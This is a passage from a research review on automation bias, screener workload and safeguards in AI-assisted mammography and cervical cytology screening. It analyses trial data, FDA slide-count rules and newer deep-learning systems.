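The second difference measures automation bias. Without the no-advice condition, a researcher can easily mistake an ordinary error for deference. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in breast imaging, classes an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. Some readers would have given that wrong answer without the AI, so the researcher has to subtract the unaided error rate.

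An ordinary trial can miss both effects because it measures only their combined result. This may have happened in a British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that places "prompts" on suspicious areas of a mammogram. Fifty readers judged 180 cases with and without prompts, and on average the prompts made no significant difference. The software had failed to prompt about 16 of the 60 cancers. If prompts had improved detection of the other 44 by four percentage points, and the lack of prompts had reduced detection of the 16 by 11 points, the two effects would have cancelled out.

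Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, looked for this hidden harm. They built a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, deliberately including 20 cancers that the software had got wrong. It had marked only the wrong place on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the cases with the software's prompts. Their results were so poor that the team recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

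| Type of case | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, not marked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, not marked | 94% | 88% |

Readers with prompts recognised fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without prompts. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers may have searched less carefully when the software had marked nothing, while others may have noticed an abnormality but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The second explanation would mean that readers were using the software to diagnose abnormalities, when its designers had intended it to help find them.

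The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked film. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases, and nobody had warned the readers that the software would do so much worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had become more useful. Whether this was bias or a sensible habit that stopped working depends partly on the definition, but patients would have been harmed either way.

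The prompted readers may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone, a weakness in the experiment that is not visible in the headline comparison. They also did worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, where the prompts should have helped, and better on normal cases. The team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because it planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

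This general reluctance could account for much of the gap. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, according to six experienced readers who re-examined them. Excluding these cancers, correct decisions on unmarked cancers fell from 54% without prompts to 33% with them. The drop on correctly marked cancers was smaller in percentage points, from 90% to 81%. But the odds of a correct decision (the ratio of right to wrong decisions) fell by almost the same proportion, 58% for unmarked cancers and 53% for marked ones. The prompted group included more radiologists than the other group, so lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain its poorer results.

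Stronger evidence comes from the original trial, in which the same people had read every case with and without prompts. Povyakalo, a member of the same team, later led a reanalysis that separated easier cancers from harder ones. For the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. For the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered it by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones. The 14.5-point figure is very rough because it comes from so few readers and cancers, but the reanalysis shows how a trial can find no average effect even when the software helps some readers and hinders others.

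### Newer experiments with AI advice

More recent systems often suggest a diagnosis, which gives readers something more definite to defer to. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

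With correct suggestions, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. Ordinary search failure could hardly cause drops this large. However, nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment shows how strongly the advice influenced readers but not how they would have done alone. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them.

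*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include a reading without advice. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without those false marks, but in only seven with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study directly measures commission errors, although each group had only a few readers. It also suggests that experience protects against them, at least partly, as it did among the radiologists who rated mammograms.

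People who change their minds because of a machine are not always deferring to it. The machine may have drawn their attention to a lesion they had missed, as it is meant to do. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had altered their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons were fairly evenly split between having overlooked something that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. People may not know why they changed their minds, so such answers are weaker evidence than a comparison of how people respond to right and wrong advice.

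Studies in other specialties have found similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In another experiment, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases. The pathologists' task is the closest to cytology, since they also judge cells and tissue on slides.

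Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a good system would give, so they don't show that assistance does harm on balance. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. The best evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials. In a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Readers in that trial may well have followed some of the AI's mistakes and still found more cancer overall.

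### Which explanation fits the cytology findings

Automation bias should cause the most harm when the machine is wrong, because people may then copy its errors. In 46 of the 61 misses reviewed from machine-guided screening in Manchester, the machine had selected the right fields, so the screener had no machine error to repeat. Monotony, haste, poor context and the prevalence effect explain these misses more naturally.

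The mammography results also don't apply directly to guided cytology, because readers in those experiments received signals that a guided microscope doesn't give. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, the most damaging signal was probably an unmarked film, which readers took to mean that nothing was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave readers an explicit rating. The nearest equivalent in cytology is FocalPoint's No Further Review result, from which the rapid reviewers in Manchester knew that the machine had classified a slide as low-risk.

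| Finding | What it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guided screeners passed fields that contained abnormal cells | Ordinary search or judgement failure | The machine had selected the right fields |
| PAPNET readers noticed high-grade cells but graded them too low | Ordinary judgement failure | PAPNET suggested no grade |
| Manchester's guided screeners made fewer low-grade calls | Evidence against widespread commission errors | Deference to the machine's selections should have led to more calls, though reassurance remains possible |
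| Guided screeners missed disease outside the selected fields | Cannot tell | The procedure told them to stop after the last field |
| Rapid reviewers found at most one of ten CIN2+ cases in slides the machine had passed | Cannot tell | They knew the machine's result, but they also had only 90 seconds |
| Some PAPNET readers checked 10% of smears under the microscope and others 90% | Cannot tell | They clearly differed in how far they relied on the pictures, but nobody compared their errors |

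None of these cytology findings shows automation bias on its own. If it occurred, it most likely occurred in the rapid reviews. The mammography and brain-scan experiments make it more plausible that knowing the machine's result influenced the reviewers, but they don't show by how much.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle the question for guided fields. Researchers could show two groups of screeners the same fields, telling one group that a machine had selected them as the most suspicious on the slide and the other that they were a random sample. If the first group called more healthy fields abnormal, it would be making commission errors. If it passed more diseased fields, the machine's involvement would be making screeners less careful even when it had found the right cells. If both groups missed the same number of diseased fields, better training or slower work would probably help more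 than warnings about trusting the machine.

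## Which safeguards kept human review effective?

Guidance shortened the search, and laboratories could use the time saved to read each slide more carefully or to read more slides. In Manchester, guided screeners read 19 or 20 slides an hour, more than twice the manual rate. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that daily output rose only 60% to 80%, presumably because the rest of the job did not speed up. British guidelines allowed at most five hours a day at the microscope, or about 100 guided slides at that pace, while American rules allowed up to 200 a day.

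Workload limits are the safeguard with the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from only a few screeners. Some evidence also supports viewing slides quickly before the main reading and letting the machine choose which negatives to recheck. Laboratories adopted the other safeguards mainly on professional judgement.

### How US rules count a guided slide

An American screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least an eight-hour workday to examine that many. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target (eCFR). A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. The figure of 100 came from expert consensus, according to the FDA presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016).

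Guided screening did not fit this rule well, because looking at 22 fields takes less work than reading a whole slide. FDA at first gave each machine its own daily limit, 200 slides for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint GS, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Inspectors then found laboratories calculating their workloads incorrectly, Gagnon (2012) reported. In 2010 FDA set out one method for both machines:

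- A slide on which the screener looks only at the fields counts as half a slide.
- A full manual reading counts as one slide.
- A slide that needs both counts as one and a half.

The total must not exceed 100. In one of FDA's examples, a screener reads 15 conventional smears and 20 liquid-based slides manually, checks only the fields on 60 slides, and goes on from the fields to a full reading on another 20:

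15 + 20 + (60 × 0.5) + (20 × 1.5) = 95

This screener has handled 115 slides and could handle ten more if none needed a full reading. Someone who did only guided screening could read 200 slides if none needed a full reading, but only 142 if one in five did.

At 200 slides a day, a screener has 144 seconds for each slide. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) estimated that handling the slide and using the computer takes 91 seconds. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

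The original limits for the machines came from the manufacturers' trials, which extrapolated daily rates from shorter sessions. Elsheikh points out that one ThinPrep screener's rate of 230 slides a day came from an average of 4.2 hours of screening. In the FocalPoint GS trial, no screener with reported data averaged more than five hours. The trials therefore did not show that anyone could keep up these speeds for a full day.

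### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, tested the effect of speed at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Three screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the team asked them to aim for a pace about 15% higher still. Colleagues rescreened every slide. Elsheikh summarises a study by Levi and colleagues that used the same design with three screeners on FocalPoint GS.

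| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest phase | FocalPoint GS, usual pace | FocalPoint GS, fastest phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Daily workload by FDA's 2010 method | 66 | 83 | 67 | 79 |

The last row applies FDA's weights to the figures above it. In both studies, screeners reported fewer abnormalities when their workload was about 80% of the legal maximum.

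In the ThinPrep study, rescreening found 11 missed abnormal slides in the first phase and 21 in the last. As a share of abnormal slides, misses rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues also report a p-value below 0.01, which they calculated after tripling the number of misses because rescreening finds only about 30% of them. Tripling may give a better estimate of how many slides the screeners missed, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, since the team still observed only 32 misses.

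The fall in abnormal results is also less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports that 8.3% of slides in the last phase were abnormal, but its tables list either 300 or 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which is 9.7% or 8.6%. A fall from 10.4% to 9.7% could easily be due to chance.

Many of the abnormalities that the hurried screeners stopped reporting may have been harmless. The share of "atypical" slides that tested positive for HPV rose from 48% to 59%, which Elsheikh took as evidence that the missed abnormalities were real. But HPV-positive atypical slides made up about 3% of all slides in both phases, so most of the decline in atypical reports was among HPV-negative slides, which are much less likely to come from women with disease. The extra misses that rescreening found are better evidence that speed did harm.

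In interviews, the screeners described how they had saved time. They stopped looking just outside the fields, although their laboratory normally encouraged it, ignored subtle changes that would usually have prompted a full reading, and no longer showed difficult cases to colleagues. Two used a timer. The screeners occasionally couldn't tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The team had told them the higher figure was not a quota, but they treated it as one. All three said they could not work like this routinely.

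Neither study had a comparison group that kept to its usual pace throughout, so differences between the women screened in each phase may have affected the results. The Indianapolis screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful.

### Speed per hour and slides per day

Manchester's guided screeners read more slides an hour than the Indianapolis group did even in its fastest phase, when it averaged 16.3. If the two teams measured time in similar ways, haste could explain some of the Manchester misses. A daily limit would not have prevented haste, since a rise of 60% to 80% on the manual readers' 40 to 42 slides a day comes to only about 64 to 76 guided slides.

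Daily totals of that size ought to be safe, according to a review by Renshaw and colleagues that Elsheikh summarises. They compared published studies of the ThinPrep system, counting every slide equally. Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy. Guided screeners consistently found more high-grade disease than manual readers at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103. Manchester's workload was in that middle range, yet its guided screeners found less disease than its manual readers. A minimum time per slide might therefore protect against rushing better than a daily limit.

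Hologic, the maker of a newer system that shows AI-selected images on a monitor, found no link between readers' speed and accuracy. The system's instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), report median times of 46 to 148 seconds per case for 12 readers, whose speed explained almost none of the variation in their sensitivity (r² = 0.003). Each review counts as half a slide, so a reader may do 200 a day. But the speed analysis compared quick readers with slow ones, and some people may be both quick and accurate. It cannot show what happens when the same person has to speed up, which the Indianapolis study tested.

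### The profession's lower limit

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by FDA's method. If one slide in five needs a full reading, this allows 100 actual slides. An individual may exceed 70 because the limit applies to the laboratory's average (Elsheikh 2015). The task force also recommended no more than seven hours of Pap screening a day, with mandatory breaks, citing evidence that most screeners become less accurate after four hours.

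The legal maximum is still 100, although the screeners' own professional society agreed that this was too high and that 70 might be more appropriate. Roberson (2012) reported the society's position to the government's laboratory advisers in *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening*.

The recommended figure of 70 slides a day fits the two experiments, whose screeners did the equivalent of 66 and 67 slides a day at their usual pace. But the same small group produced the recommendation and much of the evidence. Elsheikh chaired the task force and was an author of both experiments, and Renshaw was also a member. The experiments did not test a range of workloads between the usual pace and the fastest, so the exact figure is partly a matter of judgement.

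Many laboratories already worked well below the legal limit. In a survey of 31 laboratories with 312 screeners, every hospital laboratory averaged fewer than 100 actual slides a day, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. But large commercial laboratories hardly took part, and they may have had the strongest incentive to increase output.

FDA later considered a more individual method of counting slides. Gutierrez proposed software that would give each screener personal weights for field-only and full readings. The weights would start from the median times in a federal study of 102 screeners and change with the screener's recent work. Personal weights could make the count more realistic, but the study timed the screeners and did not measure what they missed. If the weights depended on speed alone, a screener who rushed would be allowed more slides.

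### Reading the whole slide after one suspicious field

The full reading that follows a suspicious field lets the screener look for worse cells elsewhere and grade the abnormality in context. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, which Elsheikh and colleagues cite, 10.5% of low-grade cases were classed as only atypical until the full reading.

Passamonti and colleagues, whose work Kitchener and colleagues summarise, used FocalPoint GS on 37,306 conventional smears. Screeners who looked at the fields sent 97% of high-grade slides and 98% of low-grade slides for a full reading. The true percentages are probably lower, because the team checked the slides with only a rapid manual look, which would have missed some disease.

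The rule doesn't help if the screener fails to recognise the abnormal cells in the fields, as happened in most of the reviewed Manchester misses. It also gives a busy screener a reason to dismiss a doubtful cell. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an Irish laboratory that read only 3% of its slides in full.

To discourage this, the task force recommended reading at least 15% of guided slides in full, or twice the percentage called abnormal if that is higher. This rule is a weak warning system, partly because a screener who overlooks abnormalities also lowers the required percentage, though never below 15%. The Indianapolis screeners still met the rule in their fastest phase, when they read 20.1% of slides in full and needed to read only 16.6%. None of these studies compared guided screening with and without the rule, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

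### Choosing which negatives to recheck

American law requires laboratories to complete a 10% recheck before they report the results, and much of that recheck is random. FocalPoint GS instead selects the 15% of negative slides it ranked most suspicious. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, state that this finds more missed cases than a random recheck, but they do not say how many more.

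In the Manchester rankings, the most suspicious group contained 14% of the ranked routine slides and 68% of the known CIN2+ cases. As a rough illustration, suppose screeners have wrongly passed 100 slides from women with disease, and a second reader recognises 30% of those they recheck. A random 10% recheck would include ten of the missed slides, and the second reader would find three. A random 15% recheck would find between four and five. If the machine ranked the missed slides as it ranked the known cases, the 15% it ranked most suspicious would include about 68 of them, and the second reader would find about 20.

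That is probably too optimistic, because slides that people miss are often hard for the machine too. But even if the machine's selection contained only 30 of the missed slides, the second reader would find nine, three times as many as with the random 10%.

Better selection of slides for rechecking may also have contributed to the large benefit that Wilbur and colleagues reported for FocalPoint GS. Their trial paired guided screening with machine-selected rechecks and manual screening with manual quality control, so the ten fields alone may not explain the rise in sensitivity.

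Choosing better slides to recheck does not help the second reader recognise what is on them. Khalbuss and colleagues report that knowing the original diagnosis affects how much disease a reviewer finds, and suggest that digital systems could hide that diagnosis. Hiding it would achieve little if the recheck included only slides first read as negative, because the reader would already know the diagnosis. The laboratory would also have to mix in some abnormal slides.

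### Planting known abnormal slides

Farnsworth's and Halford's teams both used planted slides to measure detection with PAPNET. A laboratory that plants slides knows how many abnormalities the reader should find in them, which it never knows for routine work. Neither team tested whether planting slides made people better at finding real disease.

American cytology regulations do not require planting as a quality control. They do require periodic proficiency tests on standard slides, but screeners know when they are being tested and may be more careful than usual.

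A laboratory could learn little about an individual screener from a few planted slides. If a screener found 16 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 56% to 94%. Laboratories would need to combine results over many months to tell a good screener from a mediocre one.

The prevalence effect gives some reason to think that planting abnormal slides could raise detection by making them less rare. But to raise the share with CIN2+ from Manchester's 1.3% to 5%, a laboratory would have to add about 39 slides for every 1,000 routine ones. If each one led to a full reading, they would use up 58 slides of the reviewers' workload allowance. It is also unclear how much this would help, because the experiments with cytologists tested a much larger change in prevalence.

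### Finding out who is missing disease

American laboratories must compare each screener's results with those of the laboratory as a whole and look into any differences. When a woman has a high-grade result or cancer, they must also re-examine any negative slides she had in the previous five years. This re-examination can uncover mistakes, though often years after the screener made them.

The ordinary recheck finds so few misses that it's hard to judge individual screeners by them. In Indianapolis, rescreening every slide from three people for three weeks found 11 misses. Rechecking a random tenth of the slides would have found about one, or about two in the fastest phase, so a laboratory relying on the recheck could not have noticed that the share of missed abnormalities had nearly doubled.

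Changes are easier to see in the percentage of slides that a screener calls abnormal, because every slide contributes to it. A fall can mean more missed disease or fewer false alarms, so laboratories need to consider it alongside HPV and biopsy results. Comparing laboratories is harder. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), a survey of American and other laboratories, notes that many quality measures lack clear definitions and that laboratories may use them differently.

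Rapid prescreening gives a laboratory more information, because a colleague looks quickly at every slide before the main reading and the laboratory then compares the two results. The colleague sees abnormal slides as well as negative ones and does not know anyone else's decision. Manchester's rapid reviewers, by contrast, knew that the machine had passed their slides.

Brimo and colleagues (2009) tracked screeners' routine performance with rapid prescreening and found that performance improved over time. Elsheikh and colleagues cite this as evidence that feedback can help, but note that those screeners read conventional smears manually, at fewer than 50 slides a day. Feedback may help less when a guided screener has only a few seconds for each field.

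## Has deep learning changed the result in cervical screening?

Guided screeners in Manchester found fewer cases than manual readers, mainly because they judged abnormal cells normal after the machine had shown them those cells. Newer machines use deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from labelled images to distinguish types of cell. In most studies, people using these systems find more abnormal slides and read slides much faster. But much of the improvement has been among weak or inexperienced readers, and people still judge some slides normal that the software alone classes as abnormal.

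### A gallery beside the whole slide

The main example is Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorised on 31 January 2024. A scanner photographs the whole slide at several depths, so that cells at different heights are all in focus. A neural network then searches the image, which may contain 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and selects the cells and clusters most useful for a diagnosis. The reader sees 30 of them on a monitor, in five rows of six, and can call up another 30. The system gives priority to abnormal cells in the first four rows and shows any infectious organisms in the last.

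The image of the whole slide appears beside this gallery, so a reader who is unsure about a cell can see its neighbours within seconds, which PAPNET's pictures did not allow. This should help with cells at the edge of a field and with dark clumps, both of which caused misses in Manchester. However, the software groups the pictures by diagnostic category, so a cell's row hints at its grade. This hint, which PAPNET and the guided microscopes did not give, creates a new way for readers to follow a machine's mistake.

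Before calling a slide negative, the reader must look at the entire gallery. A reader who is still uncertain must examine the glass slide under a microscope. Searching the rest of the digital image is optional, according to Hologic's instructions (2023).

The older ThinPrep system required screeners to read the whole slide under the microscope after finding one abnormal field. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) points out that Genius has no such rule. Readers therefore have less reason to dismiss a doubtful cell to avoid extra work, but the procedure doesn't prompt a second look when a reader is confident and wrong.

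### The American authorisation study

Hologic tested Genius at four American laboratories on 1,994 slides made from leftover sample fluid. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytologist and one pathologist each read all of the laboratory's slides manually, then with the older ThinPrep Imaging System, and then with Genius. The pathologist saw only the slides that the cytologist had not called negative.

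Three separate teams decided the correct diagnosis by majority. If no two teams agreed, their pathologists examined the slide together. The study had no tissue samples to show which women had disease, so it measured agreement with experts about the cells on the slide.

FDA's decision summary gives the results below, counting each slide once for every team that read it.

| Threshold | Sensitivity: Genius | Sensitivity: older ThinPrep system | Sensitivity: manual | Specificity: Genius | Specificity: older ThinPrep system | Specificity: manual |
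|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical or worse | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 92.2% |
| Low-grade or worse | 89.1% | 87.7% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Possible high-grade or worse | 87.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| High-grade or worse | 81.5% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Cancer | 66.7% | Not given | 66.7% | 98.5% | Not given | 98.5% |

Genius was significantly more sensitive than manual reading at the three thresholds from low-grade to high-grade, and significantly less specific at all four thresholds below cancer. Its advantage over the older ThinPrep system was smaller. Every team used Genius last, and the gap between readings could be as short as two weeks, so some readers may have remembered difficult slides.

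### Better grading of the worst slides

The rise in high-grade sensitivity from 74.0% to 81.5% came from better grading, not from overlooking fewer dangerous slides. The teams made 762 readings of high-grade slides by each method. They called 49 of these only atypical or low-grade with Genius, compared with 91 manually, and called 23 negative with each method. They also called four of 96 readings of cancer slides negative with Genius, compared with one manually.

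They did overlook fewer of the milder abnormalities. Among 579 readings of low-grade slides, they passed 11 as negative with Genius and 31 manually.

Readers also graded slides too high more often with Genius. They called 94 readings of low-grade slides at least possibly high-grade, compared with 34 manually. Among 3,753 readings of negative slides, they reported high-grade changes or cancer 32 times with Genius and 12 times without it. Grouping the pictures by category may have encouraged this. Seeing the worst cells side by side could also make people more willing to call them high-grade, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

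The results varied widely between laboratories. At one, high-grade sensitivity rose from 54.4% to 83.8% with Genius, and that laboratory contributed 60 of the 64 extra correct high-grade readings. At the other three combined, sensitivity was 80.1% without Genius and 80.7% with it. Sensitivity fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at the laboratory with the best manual readers. This resembles the British mammography trial, where prompts hindered the most discriminating readers on the harder cancers.

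Cantley and colleagues found a modest benefit at the University of Michigan, where nine staff read 319 cases with both Genius and the microscope. Of the 155 cases with an abnormal original result, they called 40 negative with Genius and 48 with the microscope. Some of these were probably not readers' errors, because the team made new slides from leftover fluid, which may have contained few abnormal cells. Cytologists' average reading time fell from 7.1 minutes to 3.8 with Genius. One author worked for Hologic.

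Another American validation had only 11 discordant results among 890 tests, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. The validation counted a result as concordant when at least two of three readers using Genius got it right. This could hide individual readers' mistakes, which matter because a single cytologist usually decides that a slide is negative in routine work.

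### Did the gallery leave out the abnormal cells?

The high-grade slides that teams passed with Genius were almost entirely different from those they passed manually. The same team passed the same slide both ways in only one of the 762 pairs of readings, about as many as expected if the two sets of misses were unrelated. In 20 of the 23 misses with Genius, the team had called the slide at least possibly high-grade under the microscope, so the slide did contain abnormal cells that these readers could recognise. Either the gallery had left those cells out (a location error) or the readers had dismissed them (an interpretation error).

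FDA lists these as two separate risks, but its summary does not give how many misses came from each. The best evidence comes from a smaller test of the gallery itself. Hologic scanned 37 slides, 30 of them abnormal, three times on each of three scanners. Three cytologists classified every picture in every gallery without knowing the correct diagnosis. They marked at least one picture as abnormal in all 810 readings of the abnormal slides, and in 98% of those readings they rated at least one picture at least as severe as the correct diagnosis.

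This suggests that location errors are uncommon, but 810 readings of 30 slides are much weaker evidence than readings of 810 different slides. With no failures among 30 slides, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The slides also seem to have been fairly easy. The cytologists always marked at least 12 abnormal pictures on each of the five high-grade slides, whereas missed slides often have very few abnormal cells.

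If the gallery performs as well on difficult slides, most of the misses in the main study were interpretation errors, as in Manchester. To confirm this, someone would have to reopen the galleries that the system stored for the missed slides. No published study of a deep-learning cervical system appears to have done so. The American trial of a competing system, Techcyte SureView, which planned to include 4,596 samples, may not settle the question either. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), gives overall sensitivity and specificity as the main outcome.

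### A randomised trial with inexperienced readers

The strongest result in favour of deep learning comes from China. Xue and colleagues ran a randomised crossover trial, published in 2026, with slides from 1,920 women having routine screening at four centres. Four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read each slide once under a microscope and once on a screen with the help of deep-learning software, in random order and at least four weeks apart.

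Sensitivity was 85.7% with assistance and 71.3% without it, a difference of 14.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 21.1). Specificity was 86.5% with assistance and 85.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median reading time fell from 175 seconds to about 30.

Memory might have favoured one method in the American study, but it should not have done so overall here, because half of the slides had the assisted reading first. But the readers knew when they had assistance, and the two methods differed in display as well as in the help they gave. Senior cytopathologists decided the correct answers from the slides, without confirmation from tissue. The large gain may also depend on who was reading, since experienced screeners who already find most abnormalities have less to gain.

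The software alone found more of the abnormal slides than these readers did with its help. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that the software alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0%. So for every 100 abnormal slides, the assisted readers passed as normal at least six that the software had classed as abnormal. The number could be higher, since the readers may also have found some that the software missed. But they raised about 2.5 fewer false alarms per 100 normal slides than the software alone.

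Of the figures in the newer trials, this comes closest to a count of abnormalities that people dismissed after a machine had found them. Some of these may not have been interpretation errors, because the software may have classed a slide as abnormal without displaying cells that would convince a person. The dismissed abnormalities may also have been mild. The software alone missed no slides with high-grade changes or worse, but the published summaries do not give the assisted readers' figure for those slides.

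Other studies also found that people mainly removed false alarms. In the randomised trial reported in *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer*, assisted cytopathologists had higher specificity than the software alone, with no significant loss of sensitivity. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) compared a different model with senior cytopathologists in community screening. The model's sensitivity was similar (87.8% versus 85.4%), but its specificity was lower (83.1% versus 90.1%). Correcting false alarms is useful because each one may send a healthy woman for further examination, but it is difficult to do without also dismissing real disease.

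### Judging the slide before seeing the machine's answer

Readers might resist a machine's mistakes better if they formed their own opinion first. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) tested this and other arrangements with 108 cytopathologists and 1,620 archived slides. In "second" mode, as researchers usually use the term, people read the slide before seeing the software's output. In "concurrent" mode they have the output from the start, and in "triage" mode the software sorts the slides first.

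| Reading mode | Gain in sensitivity | Gain in specificity | Median seconds per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Baseline 66.2% | Baseline 72.5% | 200 |
| Second | 20.2% | 13.2% | 235 |
| Concurrent | 17.3% | 10.8% | 53 |
| Triage | 16.7% | 22.3% | 130 |

Second mode gave the largest gain in sensitivity, about three percentage points more than concurrent mode, but took more than four times as long. The cytopathologists preferred concurrent mode, and a busy laboratory probably would too. The extra gain from reading first could reflect less deference to the software or simply more time with the slide.

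Nobody seems to have tested how readers of cervical slides respond to wrong AI output. In the closest experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of evaluations they abandoned an initially correct answer after wrong advice.

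Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but people seemed to rely more heavily on bad advice when hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), apparently a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's suggestions also had an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have seen. Genius counts the cells on a slide but gives no numerical estimate of how abnormal they are, so anchoring may affect its readers' diagnoses less.

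### Leaving more slides unread

Deep learning could also enlarge the group of slides that nobody reads. FocalPoint could file at most 25% of slides unread. In *AI assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, software classed nearly 70% of the test slides as negative, and expert cytologists found no high-grade lesions among them. This result is encouraging, but it depends on what the experts could see, and rare misses show up only in very large samples.

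Some developers want to remove the reader altogether. *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* describes a system that scans and classifies cells automatically from start to finish. Its developers say that earlier systems all relied on people for interpretation and decisions. Genius still relies on a person to look at the gallery for every slide.

### Testing for HPV first

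Many programmes now test every sample for HPV and have people read cells only from the women who test positive. This practice could change what a screener sees more than any new software does. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization recommends the HPV test as the preferred first test, although cytology remains common in many regions.

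Manchester's figures give a rough idea of the effect. For every 1,000 women having routine tests, manual readers called about 55 slides abnormal, and about 40 of the women with abnormal slides would have tested positive for HPV. If 15% of the women with negative slides also tested positive, the laboratory would read about 180 slides instead of 1,000. The share of slides that were abnormal would rise from 5.5% to about 22%, and the share that came from women with CIN2+ would rise from 1.3% to about 7%.

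The prevalence effect suggests that readers would then miss a smaller proportion of the abnormal slides and raise more false alarms. The reduction in misses would probably be smaller than in the experiments with cytologists, where prevalence differed far more. Readers who know that every woman has tested positive may also be quicker to call a doubtful cell abnormal, whatever the prevalence. None of the deep-learning studies described here measured either effect.

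But HPV vaccination should make abnormal slides rarer again, even among women who test positive, because fewer women will develop precancer. Screeners will also read far fewer slides, so they may have trouble keeping their skills.

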